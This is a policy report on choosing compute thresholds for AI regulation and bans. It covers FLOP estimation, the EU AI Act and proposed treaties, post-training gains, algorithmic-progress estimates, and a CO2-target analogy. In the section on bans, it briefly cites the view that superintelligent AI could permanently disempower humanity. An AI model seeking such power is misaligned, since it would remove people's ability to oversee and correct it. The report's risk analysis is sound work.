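# Setting limits on AI compute or capability when the key quantity is poorly measured

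## What a numerical limit does and what it has to track

A compute limit is a rule that takes effect when the computation used to train an artificial intelligence model passes a stated figure. The European Union has such a figure in its AI Act, the United States had one in a presidential order, and several research groups have proposed agreements that would forbid training above a set amount. Computation is a practical quantity to limit because a developer can estimate it before training starts and count it afterwards. But it stands in for the point at which a model becomes able to do serious harm or to help people do it.

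Nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concedes this in the same passage where it proposes a ban at a specific figure. The ban still needs a specific figure because a company planning a training run has to know whether the run is allowed, and it can't tell from a range of plausible values.

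### Training compute and its units

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, often billions of internal numbers, by repeated arithmetic on large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of those arithmetic steps, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip performs per second. NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre chip, runs at 312 trillion operations per second, so a week of work comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

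The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, and it is a convenient reference point. Scher and colleagues put its training compute at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and describe it as near the state of the art in August 2025. One A100 chip at full speed would need about 300 years to do that much computation, which is why developers run thousands of chips in parallel. Newer models have surpassed DeepSeek-V3, but the training compute of many of them is not public.

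Limits are written as powers of ten, which makes large differences look small. 10^25 FLOP is enough to train DeepSeek-V3 about three times, and 10^27 FLOP is enough to train it more than three hundred times. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold roughly every twenty months.

Sources disagree about which computation to count. Developers first train a model in a main run, called pre-training, and then refine it with further training, called post-training. A recital of the EU's AI Act counts both, along with the computation used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because downstream developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to re-measure each time. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of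 pre-training compute. Yet they also cite estimates that post-training improvements can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A small amount of additional compute can therefore make a large difference to the model's capability, whichever counting rule the law adopts.

### From compute to harm

More training compute lowers a model's error on the task it learns from, and researchers have found that the improvement follows regular curves, known as scaling laws. Lower error tends to go with broader abilities, some of which are dangerous if misused, such as finding security flaws in software. For harm to follow, someone must misuse the ability, the model must pursue an aim its developers did not intend, or many people must come to rely on a model that fails. The amount of damage depends partly on conditions outside the model, such as the number of capable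 attackers and the quality of a society's defences. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

A regulator can place a limit at any point along this chain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes the options by what each one measures. A compute threshold limits the amount of compute used in training. It is easy to check and available early, but the paper recommends it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny. A capability threshold triggers extra safety measures once tests show that a model can do a specified thing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a policy of this type in 2023. Capability tests are more informative than a FLOP count, but they can't be run until there is a model to test.

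A risk threshold is the likelihood and severity of harm that a regulator or company will accept. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI equivalent might cap the increase in the probability that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. People want to limit risk, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that a company first set the risk it will accept, then model how the harm would come about, and use that model to identify the capability at which the risk would become too high. The company would then base its day-to-day decisions mainly on that capability.

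To set a compute limit on the same principle, a regulator also has to estimate how much training produces that capability. Every error from the earlier steps carries over into this estimate, which adds errors of its own.

The *control variable* is the quantity that is named in the rule and that inspectors can check, here training compute. The *governing quantity* determines whether harm becomes possible, which for AI is the presence of a dangerous capability. The *onset level* is the amount of training compute at which a specified dangerous capability first appears, for a given state of methods. The capability has to be specified because the ability to carry out cyberattacks and the ability to help design a pathogen may appear at different scales.

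Scher and colleagues cite an arms control precedent, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, under which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The control variable was explosive yield, and the purpose was to hinder the development of larger warheads. Both governments had a good idea of what a larger warhead would do, but negotiators of an AI limit would set a cap without comparable knowledge.

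Training compute has merits as a control variable. Heim and Koessler point out that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without seeing a developer's trade secrets, and that a developer who cuts compute to stay under a limit will generally end up with a weaker model. But verification is difficult in practice. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on an open letter whose signatories complain that the EU's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and who want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use.

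### What is unknown

Uncertainty about the right figure has several parts, and a regulator could resolve any one of them and still set a bad limit.

The most obvious unknown is where the onset level lies. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they note that no one can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. If an existing model trained at some scale proves harmless, the onset level for models built with the same methods is probably higher, but this doesn't show how much higher.

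A second problem is that compute tracks capability only loosely, because developers differ in their data, algorithms and post-training work. This problem would remain even if someone found the onset level for a typical model. Heim and Koessler observe that some models with very high training compute may raise little concern, while certain models with low compute could present significant risks. Any compute limit would therefore have exceptions both above and below it.

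The onset level also falls over time. As algorithms improve, developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed limit permits steadily more capable models. Suppose the onset level for some capability is 10^27 FLOP today and better methods divide it by three every year. After four years it would be 81 times lower, about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could try to correct for this by counting *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms so that equal values mean roughly equal capability. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure.

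Better algorithms are a reason to lower a limit over time, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise one. Closer study may show that models above the limit pose limited risks, or society may become better at absorbing attacks and failures. Closer study would correct a mistaken estimate of danger, while stronger defences would reduce the harm from models that are just as capable as before.

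### Triggers for scrutiny and bans

How much a wrong threshold matters depends heavily on what happens when a model crosses it. In the EU, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and take on extra duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording of these duties. The provider may still train and sell the model, but it must test the model, including by adversarial means, assess and reduce what the AI Act calls systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

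If such a trigger is too low, developers pay for assessments that find nothing and officials have less time for each model. The number of models covered grows quickly as the trigger falls. European Commission guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help identify which models count as general-purpose, and The Stack reported when the guidelines came out that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at that scale. If the trigger is too high, a dangerous model may escape early examination. The Commission can partly correct that error by designating a model on other grounds, such as its evaluated capabilities, its number of users or its access to tools. A trigger only has to catch most of the models worth examining, and the examination then provides better evidence than the FLOP count.

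A ban has no such second stage. If nobody may train the model, nobody can evaluate it, so the decision depends entirely on the figure chosen. Scher and colleagues think a ban set too high could be fatal because they believe superintelligent AI, once built, could permanently disempower humanity. They accept that a ban set low would deprive society of useful AI capabilities and cause losses for industry and financial markets. A low limit is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, more actors can commit one and inspectors have a harder time finding hidden facilities.

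How far to err on the low side therefore depends on judgments about risk as well as on technical evidence. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is a thousand times smaller could accept all their evidence about compute and capability and still reject the limit they propose.

One agreement can serve both functions. The same draft agreement requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and bans runs above 10^24. An international technical body can authorise exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models, because many of them took more than 10^24 FLOP to train and their developers have released some of them openly.

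### Limits in force and proposed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected those models, and share safety test results. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California and New York have since used the same figure in state laws. The figures for the proposed bans come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight international proposals and found that four specify a limit. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

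| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of DeepSeek-V3 | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | about 3 | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | about 33 | Notification, security reporting, sharing of test results | Rescinded |
| State laws in California and New York | 10^26 | about 33 | Safety disclosure and incident reporting | Enacted |
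| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | about one third | Ban; monitoring above 10^22 | Proposed |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | about 3 | Ban | Proposed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | about 330 | Ban; licence required above 10^25 | Proposed |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | about 330 | Ban; licence required above 10^25 | Proposed |

The Commission can change the EU's 10^25 threshold by delegated act, without rewriting the law. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. An amendment to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, but it dealt mainly with other parts of the law. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the systemic-risk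 obligations for the largest models continue as planned, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged. The 10^25 threshold therefore still appears to be in force in late 2026.

The EU threshold also has a different target from the proposed bans. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model above 10^25 FLOP to match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because the threshold is meant to identify models by rank, the Commission has a reason to raise it as the leading models use more compute. With a ban aimed at a fixed level of danger, there is a reason to lower the limit over time, because better algorithms let smaller training runs reach that level.

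Two of the proposals also cap processing speed, Miotti and colleagues at 10^19 FLOP/s and Aguirre at 10^20 FLOP/s. Hardware running continuously would perform 10^27 operations in about four months at the higher rate and in a little over three years at the lower one. Two plans with the same limit on total compute can therefore differ tenfold in how fast anyone could approach it.

The limits in the four proposed bans differ by up to a factor of a thousand. The strictest would have prohibited training DeepSeek-V3, while the most permissive would allow a run more than three hundred times as large. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it takes about five years to increase a thousandfold. The difference between triggers and bans can't explain this gap, because all four limits are prohibitions and all four proposals aim to prevent catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

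## How uncertain each input is

A regulator choosing a figure from that thousandfold range needs four estimates: how much compute a training run uses, how much capability developers add after pre-training, how fast better methods reduce the compute needed, and where the onset level lies. Training compute can usually be estimated to within about a factor of two, but estimates of the onset level for human-level AI range from roughly 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

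### Training compute

Analysts can work out training compute from the model's design or from the hardware. The design method counts operations per token, which is a word or part of a word. During training, the computer runs the model forward to predict a token, which takes about two operations for each parameter. It then runs backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. For the whole run this gives

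C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, only part of the network is active for each token, and N then counts only the active parameters.

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. The result is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. About 5 percent of Llama's training used texts of 131,000 tokens, while most of the rest used texts of about 8,000. A more detailed count that includes this computation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6 percent.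 Both counts rely on Meta's description of the model and its data, so the close match supports the formula but can't confirm the description.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. Utilisation in language model training is typically between 20 and 60 percent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the usual number format. At 40 percent utilisation, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, compared with 134 days at 20 percent and 45 days at 60 percent. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the training time, but not the utilisation, could therefore estimate compute only to within a threefold range.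 The estimate also depends on the number format, since chips run about twice as fast with numbers half as long.

Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods typically agreed, and differed by at most a factor of two, even though the analysts had to guess some of the inputs. They prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because it doesn't require developers to reveal their designs. Neither method gives the exact number of operations, so they suggest that reporting rules allow a margin of error.

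When a developer discloses neither the design nor the hardware, the error in an estimate is hard to state because there is no reliable figure to check it against. The ranges above give a rough idea of its size. Suppose an analyst can tell only that a company used between 50,000 and 100,000 chips of a known type. Large training runs usually last two to four months, and utilisation has a threefold range, so the highest estimate is twelve times the lowest.

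Public databases can also contain mistakes. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used Epoch AI's compute estimates. Incorrect figures for a couple of models at first raised the estimate of yearly progress to about 200-fold, more than three times the highest headline figure Scher published. Scher corrected them and left out the models with the least certain compute.

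### Gains after pre-training

A FLOP count is a poor guide to gains from post-training, because post-training often uses very little compute. Tülu 405B was made by further training Llama 3.1 405B, and Erben and colleagues calculate that one step, training on preferences between answers, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly five orders of magnitude less than Llama's original training.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) express improvements as the additional training compute that would have had the same effect. They take a model trained with compute C and compare its test scores with and without a technique, such as access to a calculator. They then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. The ratio C′/C is the *compute-equivalent gain*.

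Toolformer is a small language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. On those tests, the fine-tuning was therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, though it used only around 0.1 percent as much compute as the original training. On question answering, a comparison with a different model shows only that the fine-tuning was worth more than a 7-fold increase.

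Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance by as much as a more than 5-fold increase in compute would, and many by as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Training a model to follow instructions was equivalent to a more than 3,900-fold increase on tests of following instructions, but gave no gain on many other language tests. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would need to know the gain on cyberattack tasks, because an average over other tasks could be badly wrong.

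Davidson and colleagues relied on comparisons in published papers instead of running their own experiments. Many of their figures are therefore lower bounds, and they put little confidence in any single one. They also measured each gain at the model scale used in the original paper. Asking a model to reason step by step tends to help larger models more, so a gain on a small model may understate the gain on a large one. The survey also doesn't settle how large the total gain is when developers combine several techniques.

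Since then, developers have started training models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that early reasoning models' gains on science and mathematics tests were equivalent to those from a tenfold increase in training compute. Nobody has established a reliable trend since, because developers publish too little about their post-training compute.

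Reasoning models also use more inference compute, which is the compute needed to produce each answer. In Scher's comparison of two Chinese models, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because its answers were much longer. A measurement that ignores inference compute would count the whole improvement as more efficient training.

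Tracking the price of reaching a fixed test score avoids this problem, since the price includes the cost of long answers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a study that separated the fall in this price into two parts. Among models whose parameters are public, cheaper hardware accounted for about a 1.3-fold fall a year and better algorithms for about a threefold fall. But it's not obvious that a limit meant to prevent catastrophe should count running costs. Scher argues that they are small next to the budgets of many malicious actors, and cites a study in which language models developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. If so, the limit should depend on whether the model can do the task.

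*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an allowance for post-training stays valid as techniques improve. It used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, fitting curves to earlier models and checking them against later ones. On four of six tests, the share of later models that scored at or below the curve was less than 2 percent off the prediction. In mathematical reasoning, however, scores at the same compute kept rising, so an allowance based on older models would have been too small.

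### Algorithmic progress

If better algorithms and training data make training three times as efficient in a year, a run of 10^25 FLOP produces the capability that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. Its effective compute, measured in the previous year's terms, is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Estimates of the yearly factor differ widely.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They measured perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token; lower is better. Their starting point was a scaling law:

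L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text, and perplexity rises and falls with it. N and D are again parameters and tokens. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and the other symbols are constants. The researchers then replaced N and D with effective values that grow at a fixed rate with publication year. They looked for the growth rates that best fit the recorded results, treating any improvement that model size and data couldn't explain as the result of better methods.

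By one estimate, the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is about a 2.7-fold reduction a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Epoch AI reports that a later recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate but widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The approach also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is false and could bias the result in either direction.

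Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used capability tests instead of text prediction. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score S for each of 179 models and related it to training compute F:

S = k ln F + b

k measures how much the score rises with more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same score with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained with the same methods, and only three families had enough data, all of them Llama models from Meta. Their average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

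The three families imply different yearly factors, however, with 5 for the original Llama models, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1. Their confidence intervals together run from 1 to 50. When k is low, compute explains less of the observed improvement and better methods must explain more. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. So the headline figure of 6 depends heavily on twelve models from one company.

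Scher's analysis for MIRI has the simplest method and gives the highest estimates. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The estimated compute needed to reach a given level fell about 60-fold a year on a weighted average across levels, and 16-fold at the median.

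Results for individual levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000. The highest figure comes from a series that begins with Grok 3, followed about a week later by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which apparently used far less compute. As Scher notes, algorithms didn't improve tenfold in that week. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowered the average to 44 but left the median unchanged. The method is also biased because it always picks the model with the least compute, so underestimating a model's compute can set the trend, while overestimating it usually has no effect. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

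### Why the estimates of progress differ

The estimates differ partly because the 2024 one covers only pre-training, while Scher's includes improvements after it. Multiplying Scher's 16 or 60 by a further tenfold gain for reasoning would therefore count some of the same progress twice.

Scher also measures *catch-up* progress, or how quickly others can reach an existing capability with less compute. Catching up is easier than going first, partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3 percent of its training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models in 2025, but their results were similar with those models included.

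If no model yet has the dangerous capability that a limit targets, nobody can distil it from an existing model, so the slower rate of progress at the frontier is the better guide to when a first model could have it. Catch-up rates become relevant once such a model exists and others try to reproduce the capability with less compute.

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains this using image recognition models as an example. If the target score is easy, older methods can reach it with a little more compute, so progress looks slow. If the target is hard, older methods might need an enormous amount of compute, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from better algorithms. Developers may also tune newer models to popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

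All three estimates treat the yearly factor as the same at every scale of training, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that it varies with scale. The study compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. In the version that Epoch AI reproduces, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the curves to 10^23 FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and data. Some measured algorithmic progress may therefore come from using a few old ideas at larger scale rather than from a steady stream of new ones. If so, a cap on compute would also slow measured progress. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. *The Economics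 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies measurements at several scales as the data that would settle this.

If post-training is included, the evidence that progress is faster than threefold a year is fairly good. One critic of Scher's method agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up progress, and forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, would fall about 13-fold in a year. Scher forecast 20-fold. Epoch AI's author guesses 10-fold for progress overall, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. But the price-based estimate, which also covers recent models, is about 3, so the higher figures are not settled.

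Policy analysis still considers the whole range. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of annual progress from threefold to 60-fold. The difference compounds, so over two years threefold annual progress cuts the compute requirement by a factor of 9, while 60-fold progress cuts it by a factor of 3,600.

### The onset level

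The best-known attempts to estimate an onset level concern AI that could do most human work or transform the economy. They don't cover narrower abilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, which could appear much earlier. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that AI companies already say they can't rule out substantial help of that kind.

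Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on *biological anchors* treats the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough to produce general intelligence. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes six hypotheses about that amount. One uses the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, and another uses all the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. Cotra gave the most weight to the hypotheses based on estimates of how much training data an artificial neural network would need.

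The low end comes from a rough calculation for a single brain. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) recounts Cotra's estimate that the brain has about 10^15 synapses, each firing about once a second. At one operation per firing, thirty years comes to about 10^24 FLOP. Using the whole of animal evolution instead raises the estimate to about 10^50 FLOP. The anchors also share one estimate of the brain's computing speed, so an error there would shift all of them together.

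Cotra combined the anchors into a weighted distribution, whose range is narrower but still very wide. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, takes its central value of 10^36.5 FLOP from this distribution and tests values from 10^33 to 10^41, a hundred-million-fold range. Developers have already passed the anchors' low-end figure of 10^24 FLOP with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and neither is the kind of AI Cotra had in mind.

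Cotra's distribution is also based on 2020 methods, so anyone using it today has to correct for algorithmic progress. Six years of progress at threefold a year would reduce 10^36.5 FLOP to about 10^33.6, while 60-fold a year would reduce it to about 10^25.8. The lower figure is less than the largest training runs have probably used, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts those above 10^26 FLOP. Nobody claims that catch-up progress ran at 60-fold a year for the whole period, but the calculation shows how an error in the rate of progress carries over into the corrected compute estimate.

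The other approach uses scaling laws. Developers train several small models, plot loss against compute and extend the curve to larger runs. To estimate the compute needed for human-level work, an analyst has to decide what loss corresponds to work of that quality. One option is the loss at which a judge could no longer distinguish the model's text from a human expert's. A model that good could presumably do the expert's written work. But a model might also do the work without imitating the expert so closely, so this method gives an upper bound on the compute needed.

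Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* corrects for this by shrinking the distribution toward 10^25 FLOP by a factor of 5/7. The factor applies to the exponent's distance from 25, so the correction, which rests on judgment, reduces an estimate of 10^32 FLOP a hundredfold, to 10^30.

The step from loss to capability is the weak point. Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, most of which has nothing to do with any dangerous ability. A model might lower its loss by getting better at common phrases or by learning to find a flaw in a program, and the average doesn't show which. An analyst can try to connect loss to benchmark scores, but would then have to show that the benchmark reflects what the model could do in the real world. Benchmark scores also have measurement errors, and on a hard test they can stay near zero over a wide range of compute before they rise, which leaves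 little to extrapolate from.

MIRI adds that scaling laws hold only for fixed algorithms and fixed data quality. A developer can use these laws to predict the loss of its next model, because it controls both. A regulator trying to predict what all developers could achieve several years from now can't hold either fixed. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if an agreement had stopped progress on algorithms and data.

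The table summarises the size of each error and the evidence that would reduce it.

| Input | Range of estimates | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Within about a factor of 2 with good information; about 12 from lowest to highest in the example of an undisclosed run | Disclosure of chips, training time and utilisation, checked against parameters and tokens |
| Gains after pre-training | Often 5 to 30 times for one technique; about 10 times for early reasoning models; from none to over 3,900 depending on the task | Published post-training compute; tests of the same model with and without each technique, at several sizes and inference budgets |
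| Algorithmic progress | Main estimates from 3 to 60 times a year; intervals from about 1 to 200 | Experiments at larger scales that also vary data and post-training |
| Onset level | 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP across the biological anchors, or 10^33 to 10^41 in *GATE*; both for broadly human-level or transformative AI | Tests that link benchmark scores to specific real-world harms; stable algorithms and data, so that scaling laws apply |

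## Limits set from past conditions and comparison cases

A regulator who can't estimate the onset level can base the limit on what has already happened. The regulator first names the harm to avoid and chooses a control variable, then finds conditions, in the past or in a comparable case, under which the harm didn't occur. The regulator sets the limit at or below the value the control variable had under those conditions.

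When the record also includes cases where the harm occurred, the danger point lies somewhere between the highest harmless value and the lowest harmful one. This reasoning doesn't require a full theory of how the harm arises. But the future case must resemble the past ones in everything that matters except the control variable, and someone has to judge whether it does.

### Carbon dioxide and the Antarctic ice

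In 2008 the air contained 385 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide (CO2), up from about 280 before industrialisation and rising by about 2 ppm a year. The European Union had adopted a goal of keeping warming to 2°C. To turn that goal into a CO2 limit, scientists needed a value for *climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2. In 1979 Jule Charney had used climate models to estimate it at 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, and almost thirty years later scientists still couldn't use models to narrow that range much.

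If CO2 were the only cause of warming, the 2°C goal would allow a concentration of 280 × 2^(2/S) ppm, where S is the sensitivity. This comes to about 445 ppm if S is 3°C, but 380 ppm if S is 4.5°C and 705 ppm if S is 1.5°C.

Hansen (2007), in *How Can We Avert Dangerous Climate Change?*, put the dangerous level of atmospheric CO2 at no more than 450 ppm and probably less. Hansen, Sato and colleagues (2008), in *Target Atmospheric CO2*, lowered the figure to at most 350 ppm, using evidence from Earth's history and changes already under way.

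The estimate started with the coldest part of the last ice age, 20,000 years ago. Climate scientists use the word *forcing* for a change imposed on the planet's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). Larger ice sheets and different vegetation reflected more sunlight, a forcing of −3.5 W/m² compared with the warm period that followed. Lower levels of greenhouse gases added another −3 W/m², and the world was about 5°C colder. Dividing 5 by 6.5 gives roughly ¾°C per W/m². Doubling CO2 is a forcing of about 4 W/m², so the sensitivity, meaning the warming from that doubling, is about 3°C, with an error of 1°C. The central value matched Charney's, but it came from the real planet, including its clouds, water vapour and sea ice.

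This calculation treats the ice sheets as a cause of the cold. Over longer periods they are also a response, because ice melts as the world warms and the darker surface it exposes absorbs more heat. Hansen and colleagues therefore plotted temperature against greenhouse gas forcing alone, using gases trapped in Antarctic ice. They found about 1.5°C per W/m², or 6°C for a doubling of CO2. At that sensitivity, the formula above gives a limit of only about 353 ppm. The right value for S depended on whether a policymaker cared about the next few decades or several centuries.

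Their most important comparison case was much older. The chemistry of shells from the deep sea floor gives a temperature history of the past 65 million years. The planet had little ice until about 34 million years ago, when glaciers spread over Antarctica. Air trapped in ice doesn't go back that far, and indirect measures of ancient CO2 disagree, so the researchers worked backwards from temperature. They used the ¾°C figure to calculate the total forcing, subtracted the effects of sunlight and ice cover, and assumed CO2 made up three quarters of what remained. Then they tried three values for CO2 just before the ice formed and compared the resulting histories with the ice-core measurements at the recent end. A value of 450 ppm fitted well, with an estimated error of 100 ppm.

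A shorter calculation gives a similar answer. The same paper estimates that 4 W/m² more greenhouse gas forcing than in recent warm periods would eventually leave the planet free of ice. If CO2 supplies three quarters of that increase, its concentration would be 280 × 2^(3/4), or about 470 ppm. Both calculations still depend on climate sensitivity, since they use the ¾°C figure. If the true sensitivity is higher, a lower concentration would be enough to melt the ice.

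A lasting carbon dioxide level of 450 ppm would probably push the Earth towards losing its ice sheets. Hansen and colleagues arrived at a lower limit of 350 ppm by looking at what was already happening at 385 ppm. Dry subtropical zones had shifted about four degrees of latitude towards the poles, mountain glaciers were retreating almost everywhere, and coral reefs were suffering from warmer and more acidic water. Sea levels in past warm periods suggested that 385 ppm would eventually raise the oceans by several metres. The researchers concluded that the limit had to be below 385 ppm.

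"Target Atmospheric CO2: Where Should Humanity Aim?" uses the planet's energy balance to work out how far CO2 would have to fall from 385 ppm. The planet was absorbing 0.5 to 1 W/m² more than it gave off, and it would keep warming until that gap closed. Doubling CO2 widens the gap by 4 W/m², so closing a gap of 0.5 W/m² takes one eighth of a halving, and 385 × 2^(−1/8) is about 353 ppm. Closing a gap of 1 W/m² takes a reduction to about 324 ppm. The paper gives the range as 325 to 355 ppm. It also says that restoring Arctic sea ice to its extent of 25 years earlier might require 300 to 325 ppm, and that 300 to 350 ppm would significantly relieve the stress on reefs.

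This last step allowed them to propose a limit even though sensitivity was so uncertain. They could calculate how much CO2 must fall for the planet to stop gaining heat without knowing how much warming each extra tonne would cause. The calculation required the size of the energy gap, which came from climate models, with support from measurements of ocean heat. The limit also assumes that other influences on the climate stay about the same. They described 350 ppm as an initial target and expected to revise it, probably downwards.

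*Paleoclimate Implications for Human-Made Climate Change* (2011) rejects the 2°C goal as unsafe because 2°C of warming would make the Earth much warmer than it was in the Eemian, an earlier warm period when the sea stood 4 to 6 metres higher than today.

Climate scientists have evidence about both tolerable and harmful CO2 levels. Civilisation developed at about 280 ppm, damage was visible at 385 ppm, and Antarctica had little ice above roughly 450 ppm. Scientists can disagree about where in that range to set the limit, but the top of the range is less than twice the bottom.

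### Planetary boundaries and the zone of uncertainty

Rockström, Steffen and colleagues (2009), in *Planetary Boundaries*, extended the approach to nine environmental processes, including climate change, ocean acidification and the loss of species. They treat the range of conditions in the Holocene, the relatively stable period that began about 10,000 years ago, as a reference point for a desirable state of the planet, because agriculture and complex societies developed in those conditions and now depend on them.

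Rockström and colleagues distinguish a threshold from a boundary. A threshold is a point in nature at which a system changes abruptly. A boundary is a value of the control variable that people choose, at what they consider a safe distance from a threshold or some other dangerous level. Because nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, there is a *zone of uncertainty* around it, and Rockström and colleagues put each boundary at the safe end of this zone. For CO2, the Antarctic evidence gave 450 ± 100 ppm, so they treated 350 to 550 ppm as the danger zone and put the boundary at 350 ppm.

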